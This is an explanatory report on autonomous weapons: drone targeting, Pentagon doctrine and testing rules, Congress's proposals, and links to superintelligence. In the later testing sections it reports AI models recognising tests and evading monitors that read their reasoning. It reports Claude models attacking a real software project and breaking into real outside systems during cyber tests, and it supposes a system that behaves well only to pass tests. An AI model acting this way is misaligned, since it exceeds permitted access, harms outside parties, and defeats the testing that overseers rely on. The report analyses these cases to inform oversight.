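2. A program that has learned from labelled pictures identifies each object and gives it a score, such as 0.9 for "tank".
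3. Someone selects an object to attack, perhaps from a list that software has ranked. In an autonomous weapon, software makes this choice, for example by attacking anything in a given area that scores above 0.95.
4. An autopilot flies the drone to the target. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the autopilot can compare the ground below with stored pictures.
5. Software keeps the target in the middle of the camera's view, steers the drone into it and sets off the warhead.

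An army can automate some of these steps and leave the rest to people. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian companies developing target recognition and last-mile steering as separate software that works on many kinds of drone.

Identifying targets is harder than the scores suggest, because most objects in a search area aren't targets. Suppose the area contains ten tanks and 990 other vehicles, and a program recognises 90% of the tanks but mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for tanks. It flags nine tanks and about 20 other vehicles. This saves a lot of searching if a person checks the list, but if a drone attacks everything on it, about two-thirds of the vehicles it attacks won't be tanks.

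### The Harpy and the Kargu-2

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. A radar has to transmit to work, so the Harpy only needs to recognise a radio signal, which is much easier than recognising a tank among trees. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because the crew doesn't choose which radar it attacks.

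The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, is much more controversial because its makers designed it to attack people. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that Turkish-backed forces of the Tripoli government had used it in 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon with a "fire, forget and find" capability, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

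The panel's wording doesn't establish that an autonomous robot killed anyone, though many journalists took this as the first such killing. The panel attributes the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, without specifying which victims each attacked. Even a drone that can attack without a data link may have had one at the time. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), by the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu, notes that an operator can fly the drone manually and that the panel doesn't say for certain that it killed anyone without supervision. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM, the manufacturer, denies that the drone strikes autonomously.

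There is therefore much better evidence that the drone was in Libya than about which mode it was used in. Wreckage is unlikely to settle the question, because the same aircraft can fly in either mode. Nasu thinks the argument about a first robot killing is a distraction. He would rather know whether the drone could recognise soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, which matters a great deal when its targets are retreating.

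### Spiderweb and the V2U

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that 117 drones took part and that live video sent over mobile networks helped guide them. Ukraine claims to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, but others dispute that figure.

The drones navigated with ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukrainian engineers used old Russian aircraft in museums to teach the drones where the planes were weakest. Janes, a defence publisher, thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets. It also quotes Ukraine's security service as saying that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route.

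These accounts are consistent if people chose the targets and software took over when the connection failed, which would make the drones semi-autonomous. A drone that lost its signal and then chose among the bombers on an airfield by itself would be harder to classify. Its classification would depend on whether "the bombers at this base" is a specific enough group for an operator to have selected.

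Russia's V2U drone is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon in use today. It searches for and selects targets by itself, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). It runs on a small Chinese computer built around a commercial Nvidia module. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

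CSIS relies partly on Ukrainian examinations of captured V2Us, which found none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Observers also saw V2Us choose targets independently and fly in coordinated groups, apparently by recognising markings on one another. The missing parts alone wouldn't show that a V2U chooses its own targets, since a drone without a radio could fly to fixed coordinates.

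A separate report by UNITED24 Media conflicts with this account. It describes a V2U that an operator can fly manually through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. Russia keeps changing the design, so both descriptions may be right about different versions. Neither description shows that the V2U is typical of drones in the war. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets.

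None of these weapons needs human-level intelligence. The Harpy recognises signals, and the Council on Foreign Relations says the AI in drones like Spiderweb's is often just simple algorithms trained on very specific data. A V2U can kill someone without being able to write a proof or plan a campaign. CSIS finds that Russia's progress came from putting narrow machine learning on ordinary commercial parts, not from a breakthrough in frontier AI.

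### Software that proposes targets

General-purpose AI matters more in headquarters, where staff sort through intelligence and decide what to attack. Anthropic's models have run on the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. Better language models could therefore improve military planning quickly, even if they did little for a drone with a small processor and a poor camera.

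AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* reports figures on target selection from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. He said the Army teaches a team coordinating artillery and other fire to handle 13 or 14 targets a day. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces struck "more than 1,000 a day", and 13,000 in 38 days.

The second pair of numbers is inconsistent, since 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, not 1,000, though 1,000 may have been the rate on the busiest days. Stanley was also comparing one team with a whole campaign. About 25 teams working at the taught rate could handle 342 targets a day without any new software. GovCIO Media reports that he said Maven was used extensively. That seems well established, but his figures don't show how many targets Maven proposed or how carefully people checked them.

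People could still have checked every target at that pace. If each check took ten minutes, 342 targets a day would take 57 hours of work, or eight people on eight-hour shifts, and 1,000 targets a day would take 21 people. When an army lets software approve targets because there are too many for people to examine, it has usually decided not to hire enough people to do the checks.

### When the rules decide

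Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can find and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril has advertised them as having an operator "on the loop", who watches and can step in. The Pentagon would call that an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator had to approve each attack, which puts a person "in the loop" and makes the weapon semi-autonomous. An army could move the same aircraft from one category to the other by changing a setting or an order, without any advance in AI.

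Rules can also be hard to apply once a weapon is in the air. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected. Even if they recognise every tank correctly, they may have gone beyond what the commander approved.

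This makes it hard to count the autonomous weapons a country has. A photograph of a drone may show its sensors and perhaps its processor, but not whether its operators have orders to approve each strike. A natural reading of Pentagon policy is that the United States doesn't field fully autonomous offensive weapons. Some projects could change this, including one to build armed jet skis that steer themselves.

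### The American plans of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It didn't publish the revision, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report. According to the document, humans currently initiate actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

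The document also warns against relying too much on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. It has a new, separate section on preventing civilian harm. The revision came within weeks of the Pentagon announcing an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school next to a naval base. Some targeting experts think software could help prevent such mistakes, for example by checking proposed targets against public maps.

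A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The new chapter describes future systems, so it doesn't contradict this. But the official was describing a practice, which the Pentagon can change more easily than a law. Its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the White House has ordered an update to the directive.

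The Pentagon also plans a new organisation. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019. A Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of 30 November with the latest dates:

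| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers, including over buying equipment |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the annual defence bill may not include it. Under the memo, Hegseth could partly work around this by delegating powers he already has.

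The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission does. Its job, according to the memo, is to rapidly build and maintain large numbers of affordable "unmanned" systems. A person may still fly an unmanned drone remotely, so the command could buy many drones without fielding any autonomous weapons. Its creation shows that the Pentagon expects drones to matter a great deal, but it is poor evidence of progress towards superintelligence.

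### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

The American government's vocabulary now makes that mistake easier. On 29 September, the day before Hegseth's announcement, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the whole order, describes it as an attempt to improve AI's public image. The order gives the new term federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. A program that can only recognise parked bombers would therefore count as "Super Intelligence".

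Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that superintelligence in its usual sense is still hypothetical. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the new name more aspirational than accurate. The order asked for a proposed legal definition within 60 days, which might eventually separate the two meanings.

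Until then, official statements about superintelligence can be true in one sense of the word and false in the other. When he announced the command, Hegseth credited "superintelligence" with helping to spread cheap precision weapons. That is reasonable if he meant image recognition and autopilots, but no intellect far beyond human ability designed those drones. On 5 December he asked Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. He could have meant better versions of today's software or the machine that Good imagined. Legislators would need to know which, because better software is an ordinary purchase, while Good's machine might be impossible to control.

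### The battlefield singularity

Some military analysts use "singularity" in a different sense. A "battlefield singularity" is a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to direct. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, imagined swarms of thousands of drones on each side of a front, reacting to one another. Commanders would watch like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in each fight.

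The scenario Scharre describes wouldn't require a technological singularity. A machine can act before people do without being smarter than they are, and his account doesn't involve AI improving itself.

A small part of warfare has been this fast for decades. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had defences with an automatic mode that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles once the crew turns it on. If a ship detects several missiles 27 kilometres away, each travelling at 300 metres a second, they will arrive in 90 seconds. An officer who needs 30 seconds to check each missile can check only three in that time. More staff can check more targets over a long campaign, but they can't increase the time available before a missile arrives.

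Even these narrow systems make mistakes. Scharre cites the American Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. Armies still have a reason to automate more, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

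Scharre compares the danger with a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone understands why. The military equivalent would be a "flash war". Suppose two automated systems answer each other's attacks once a second, each time with 10% more force. After a minute, each attack would be about 300 times as strong as the first. Both programs could be simple and follow their instructions exactly. Missiles take too long to arrive for an exchange this fast, but cyberattacks might not. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody has the authority to make both sides in a war stop fighting.

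In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty in a bunker when a warning system showed that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. His orders were to report an attack, but he had just enough time to doubt the warning. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and had a "funny feeling" about this one, so he treated it as a false alarm, which it was. Rodriguez writes that a report would almost certainly have led to retaliation. That may be too strong, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide, but they would have had even less time than he did.

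Petrov had no more information about the missiles than the computer did, but he compared its warning with what he knew about how countries start nuclear wars. Programmers could have written his reasoning into the system as a rule, but only if they had thought of the case beforehand. They couldn't have trained a program on real examples, because no surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear power has ever happened. The Soviet Union also had a computer system, VRYAN, that was supposed to predict such an attack from signs such as stocks in American blood banks. Scharre says it failed because KGB agents were rewarded for sending reports, so they sent worthless ones.

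Suppose the warning system had been set to retaliate after 20 seconds unless Petrov stopped it. He would still have been monitoring it, with the same good judgment, but he might have spent all 20 seconds reading the display. The system would have needed to be faster than the one he had, but no more intelligent. The targeting doctrine's "human monitoring" has the same problem, because it protects people only if the monitor has time to understand what the AI is doing and stop it.

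Scharre expects a battlefield singularity to be decades away, if it arrives at all. When he gave the interview in October 2025, people still flew most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, and the drones rarely worked together. Drones had also made the front more static, because neither side could gather troops for an attack without the other seeing them. He thinks cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed, and that AI will probably spread fastest there because logistics don't hold it back.

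## How are autonomous weapons tested, and would faster AI progress change that?

Before a military relies on a weapon, it tests whether the weapon works safely and as intended under realistic conditions, a process called test and evaluation. The main American rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. The latest published version took effect in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a new one.

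### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive permits autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a new one normally goes through five stages:

1. Three senior officials review the design before formal development begins. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
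2. Engineers verify and validate the hardware and software. Verification establishes whether they built what the specification describes. Validation establishes whether a weapon built that way does what its users need.
3. Testers try the weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who use countermeasures.
4. Senior officials review the weapon again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the one for research. They confirm that operators can switch it off and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
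5. Once the weapon is in service, the military collects data on it and retests it after changes.

A drone could pass verification by recognising 95% of the tanks in a specified set of pictures, then fail validation because the enemy covers its tanks with nets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles, but both still need testing. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for any weapon. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules, so a weapon with a waiver should still go through trials, although no senior official would have to look at the results. Since December 2025, the Pentagon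 has had to tell Congress about each new waiver within 30 days, but it doesn't have to report extensions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

The directive calls for the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and adds that this doesn't mean never attacking anything. It sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities.

### The overdue revision

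The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews of the text. By early December, no public report of a new version had appeared.

The Pentagon may have met the deadline without announcing it. Its April changes to the targeting doctrine became public only in June, through NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Congress should learn of a new directive sooner, because a fiscal year 2024 law requires a briefing within 30 days of any change.

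Until the Pentagon publishes the revised directive, outsiders can't know what it changes. The memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires rigorous testing and AI that people can monitor and correct. The Pentagon could meet both requirements by shortening the senior reviews and keeping the trials. Even a published revision might reveal little about practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

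### Software that nobody can read

In a conventional program, an engineer writes rules, such as "never fire outside this area", and a tester can check them one by one. A program that learned from labelled pictures may instead have millions of numerical settings. Nobody can tell from those settings how it will classify a tank half hidden by a tarpaulin, so testers have to try it and see.

Testers can't try every situation an autonomous weapon might face. Suppose ten conditions affect what a drone sees, such as weather, time of day, terrain and viewing angle, and each has ten possible settings. That makes ten billion combinations, and a simulator that ran one per second would need more than 300 years to run them all.

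Enemies also adapt. The directive lists jamming, decoys and false signals among the causes of failure, and unlike bad weather, these are chosen by an enemy. If a certain pattern of netting makes a drone mistake a tank for a lorry, random trials might reveal the mistake once in 10,000 attempts, but an enemy who discovers it can put that netting on every tank.

A weapon can do well in trials and badly in war because the test site differs from the battlefield, even if the enemy does nothing to interfere with it. Suppose a drone misidentifies 0.1% of objects in desert and 5% in forest. If testers fly 90% of their trials over desert, they will measure an error rate of 0.59%. In a war where 90% of the objects are in forest, the rate will be 4.51%, nearly eight times as high.

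### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose the Pentagon wanted to show that a drone makes fewer than one wrongful engagement in 10,000. If the drone's failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A drone with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. So if a drone does get through 30,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. In general, after n trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

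| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Days at 100 trials a day, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 300 |

A drone that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, ten times the permitted rate, would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. The full test of 30,000 trials can also reject drones that meet the permitted rate, because a drone needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 43,000 to have even odds of completing it without a failure.

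Testers may not save much time by counting every object the drone looks at as a trial, because the vehicles on one flight share the same light, camera and terrain, so a fault that affects one may affect them all. If the drone examines 50 vehicles on each flight, 600 flights give 30,000 examples, but in the worst case these count as only 600 trials, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 200.

A standard of one wrongful attack per 10,000 strikes isn't absurdly strict. It would mean one or two in a campaign of 13,000 strikes, like the one against Iran.

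### When the model changes every few months

All 30,000 trials apply to only one version of the software. If engineers replace the recognition model every three months, testers who run 100 trials a day will complete about 9,000 before they have to start again. If the system passes every trial, they will have shown a failure rate below 1 in 3,000. The 20-day drone update in the earlier example allowed four days for physical tests, enough for 400 trials. Passing all 400 would show a failure rate below about 1 in 130.

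Testers can still use some of what they learned about the old model. They can run both models on the same 30,000 recorded scenes, which might take a computer minutes, and ask people to examine only the scenes where their outputs differ. This will catch many new mistakes, but it won't reveal mistakes that both models make, and recorded scenes don't react to what the drone does. Engineers who use the same recordings repeatedly may also produce a model that is good at those recordings and little else.

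A separate safeguard can stay the same when the model changes. A short conventional program, for example, could prevent the drone from attacking outside a marked area or after a set time, whatever the model recommends, though it wouldn't protect a bus inside the area. Testers would have to check the program again only if someone altered it or its connections to the rest of the drone.

The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, but it doesn't define the phrase. Retraining a model on new images might change every parameter while leaving the design the same. Officials could reasonably call the result either a routine update or a new algorithm.

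AI makes updates faster to write, which gives testers more to do. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September treats AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. These rules are sensible but leave human review as the slow step, as it already is in commercial software.

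### Models that notice the test

Military staff use general-purpose language models to sort intelligence and plan operations. Unlike a small program that labels vehicles, these models sometimes show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quoted in November 2026, reported more such signs than in earlier models. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

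The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves the same way in trials and in service. Suppose a planning model completes 30,000 trials without a failure but recognises 27,000 of them as tests. If it behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, only the other 3,000 are good evidence of how it behaves in service, and they show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The testers may not know which 3,000 those were.

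Models' ability to recognize tests has already complicated one investigation. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute reports no resulting harm. It later replayed the scenario with several models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate, although the model often called such an attack harmful when researchers asked about it separately, so questioning a model is evidently a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

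Other models made the opposite mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them access to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

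An army can clear people from a firing range before it tests a drone. The equivalent in a cyber test is to confirm that the test network has no route to the outside. Several of the most experienced AI companies failed to do this in 2026. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so its trials and reviews don't apply to the kind of autonomous system that caused these incidents.

Armed forces also buy these models from companies and can't fully inspect how they were made. In CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the United States as a customer for technology it didn't design and can't replicate. The June memorandum addresses part of this problem by telling agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a model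 they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Without such a rule, a supplier could replace a tested model with an untested one.

### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractors' support within seven days. He projected that this would save $300 million a year. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), staffing had recovered to 45 posts by that September.

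The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from 2.1 to 3.8. Staff told the GAO that they had to cover unfamiliar subjects and lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that autonomous drones must withstand. The audit found a greater risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts.

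Hegseth presented the cuts as a way to save money and improve readiness, but sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) say the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield, were at least part of the reason.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. It has removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official explains that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. That danger is real, since AI is good at combining scattered facts, but it is a stronger reason to remove technical details than to remove every report. Lawmakers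 also point out that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports.

For a second report, from October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and those on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring matters because it is how an army would notice that a new model or battlefield had made its old trials irrelevant.

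### What Congress has ordered and proposed

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 added two testing provisions. One of them, Section 1533, creates a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) gives the deadlines as June 2027 for the method and January 2028 for the Pentagon to have assessed its major AI systems. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 October 2026 to arrange the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. If a supplier releases a model every three months, one that entered service that October will have had five successors by the time the assessments are due.

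Systems with fewer than 500 users a year don't count as major. This makes the work manageable, but Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A planning tool that 40 officers use to choose targets would fall outside the requirement.

Section 1534 creates a task force to promote "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting operational systems. The sandboxes are mainly for training and experiments, including by people with little technical knowledge, and can't replace weapon trials. The cyber incidents of 2026 are a reason to check that each sandbox is isolated.

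Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a more ambitious bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, in June 2026. It would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abandon those rules by rewriting a policy. It would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that every covered system works against adaptive enemies, including systems in programmes the office doesn't currently oversee. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

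The bill is weaker than the directive in one respect. As introduced, it gives the reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. The directive requires three officials to approve.

The bill is also lenient about updates. Each verification lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant". If a new model came out every four months, nine could enter service in that time under one verification. Even if each closely resembled the one before, the ninth could differ greatly from the first. The bill separately requires tests after changes, so each model would still be tested, but officials might not review the whole weapon again.

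The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons–Reed text into its draft of the annual defence bill, along with a repository for recording failures and near misses. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a vote to begin debate on that draft failed in July, that the House passed its own version the same month, and that staff were negotiating a compromise as of 17 November. The House version requires only that the Pentagon update its policy within a year. If Congress passes no final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that date, so his provisions would probably return.

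The robotics command proposed in the Senate draft would have its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That could make trials quicker and more realistic, because the people running them would know how troops use the drones. But the command would be testing weapons it also wanted to field, and an independent test office exists to avoid that conflict of interest.

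### The cost of waiting

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that soldiers die while a useful weapon waits for approval. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, he applies the same argument to AI, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Project Agincourt, which is preparing the new Autonomous Warfare Command, plans to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

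Civilians can also die because testing is slow. Suppose an existing weapon hits the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks and a new drone would do so once in 5,000. Over 13,000 attacks, the old weapon would make about 13 such mistakes and the drone two or three. But the drone would have only about a 0.25% chance of passing a test that required 30,000 trials without a mistake, so an army that insisted on the test would almost certainly keep using the worse weapon.

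This is a good argument for comparing a weapon with the one it would replace. Ruling out the old weapon's error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without an error, or a month at 100 a day. The Coons–Reed bill allows for a similar comparison. It would exempt a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the defense secretary reviews it, finds it safer than supervised alternatives and notifies Congress, and no defense committee objects within 30 days. Such comparisons are difficult because armies seldom know how often their present weapons hit the wrong target.

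The argument doesn't justify relying on combat to test the weapons. A fault in a model is present in every drone that carries it, so 10,000 drones could all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a soldier's misjudgment affects one attack. Combat also provides poor evidence about wrongful attacks, since the drone and whatever it hit may both be destroyed. An enemy who finds the fault first gains an advantage that a few weeks of trials might have prevented.

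The Pentagon can save time without running fewer trials. Under a recent memorandum on defences against drones, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services should not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should be finished within about ten days, and officials can grant temporary approval when tests show a low or manageable risk. This is reasonable for equipment that stays the same, but a weapon's learned model could be replaced without another safety review if officials don't treat the new model as a material change.

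### What a jump in capability would add

Armies already have reason to run enough trials of their current weapons, include opponents who adapt, retest after updates and keep monitoring the weapons in service. Models recognizing that they are being tested and leaks from cyber tests are also current problems, at least for general-purpose models. Armies would have to deal with all of these issues even if they expected no further progress in AI.

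Faster AI progress would make some testing problems worse. If AI research sped up tenfold and new models arrived every nine days, testers running 100 trials a day could complete only 900 on each model, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 300. Better AI could help testers by inventing decoys and simulating difficult scenes, but a physical flight would take as long as before. The army could also keep using an older model that it had tested properly, though this would be harder if an enemy's drones were improving every week.

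Other testing needs would arise only if AI became far more capable than people. Testers can check whether a drone correctly identified a tank by looking at the vehicle. But they might be unable to judge a campaign plan from a system that planned much better than any general, because a brilliant plan and a subtly disastrous one could look equally strange. War games would help only to the extent that the simulated enemy behaved like the real one.

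A system that understood its situation well enough might also behave well in tests just to pass them. If its goal were to enter service and it could always recognise a test, it could behave perfectly in 30,000 trials or 30 million, and testers couldn't use the 3/n rule to predict what it would do afterwards. Present models show signs of recognising tests, which is a reason to study this problem early but doesn't show that any model has such a plan. To guard against such a system, testers would need evidence from inside it about why it acts as it does, or limits that work without its cooperation. For example, a drone might be unable to fire until a person closes a separate electrical circuit. Engineers can test that circuit without knowing how intelligent the software is, although a sufficiently capable system might persuade the person to close it.

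## Does concern about superintelligence justify restricting autonomous weapons now?

Some people who expect superintelligence conclude that governments should restrict autonomous weapons now. Others want the same restrictions for reasons that would hold even if AI never improved again. Concern about superintelligence should therefore affect the decision only if it strengthens those reasons or supports additional restrictions.

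### A rehearsal for governing advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, argued in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020) that rules on autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing AGI. Rival governments would have to agree on limits and persuade their armed forces to accept them, and the institute doubted that they could learn to do this quickly once AGI was close. International bodies such as the OECD give governments little practice, because they leave out military matters to make agreement easier. The institute thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place for military powers to start, because they were unpopular with the public and AI researchers, and few manufacturers were making money from them yet.

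One reader replied that there was at least a 30% chance that the first very powerful AI would come from work on science or commercial services, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. The institute agreed that weapons rules would then matter less. So far the reader's scenario looks more likely, since the most capable systems of 2026 come from companies that sell them to the public.

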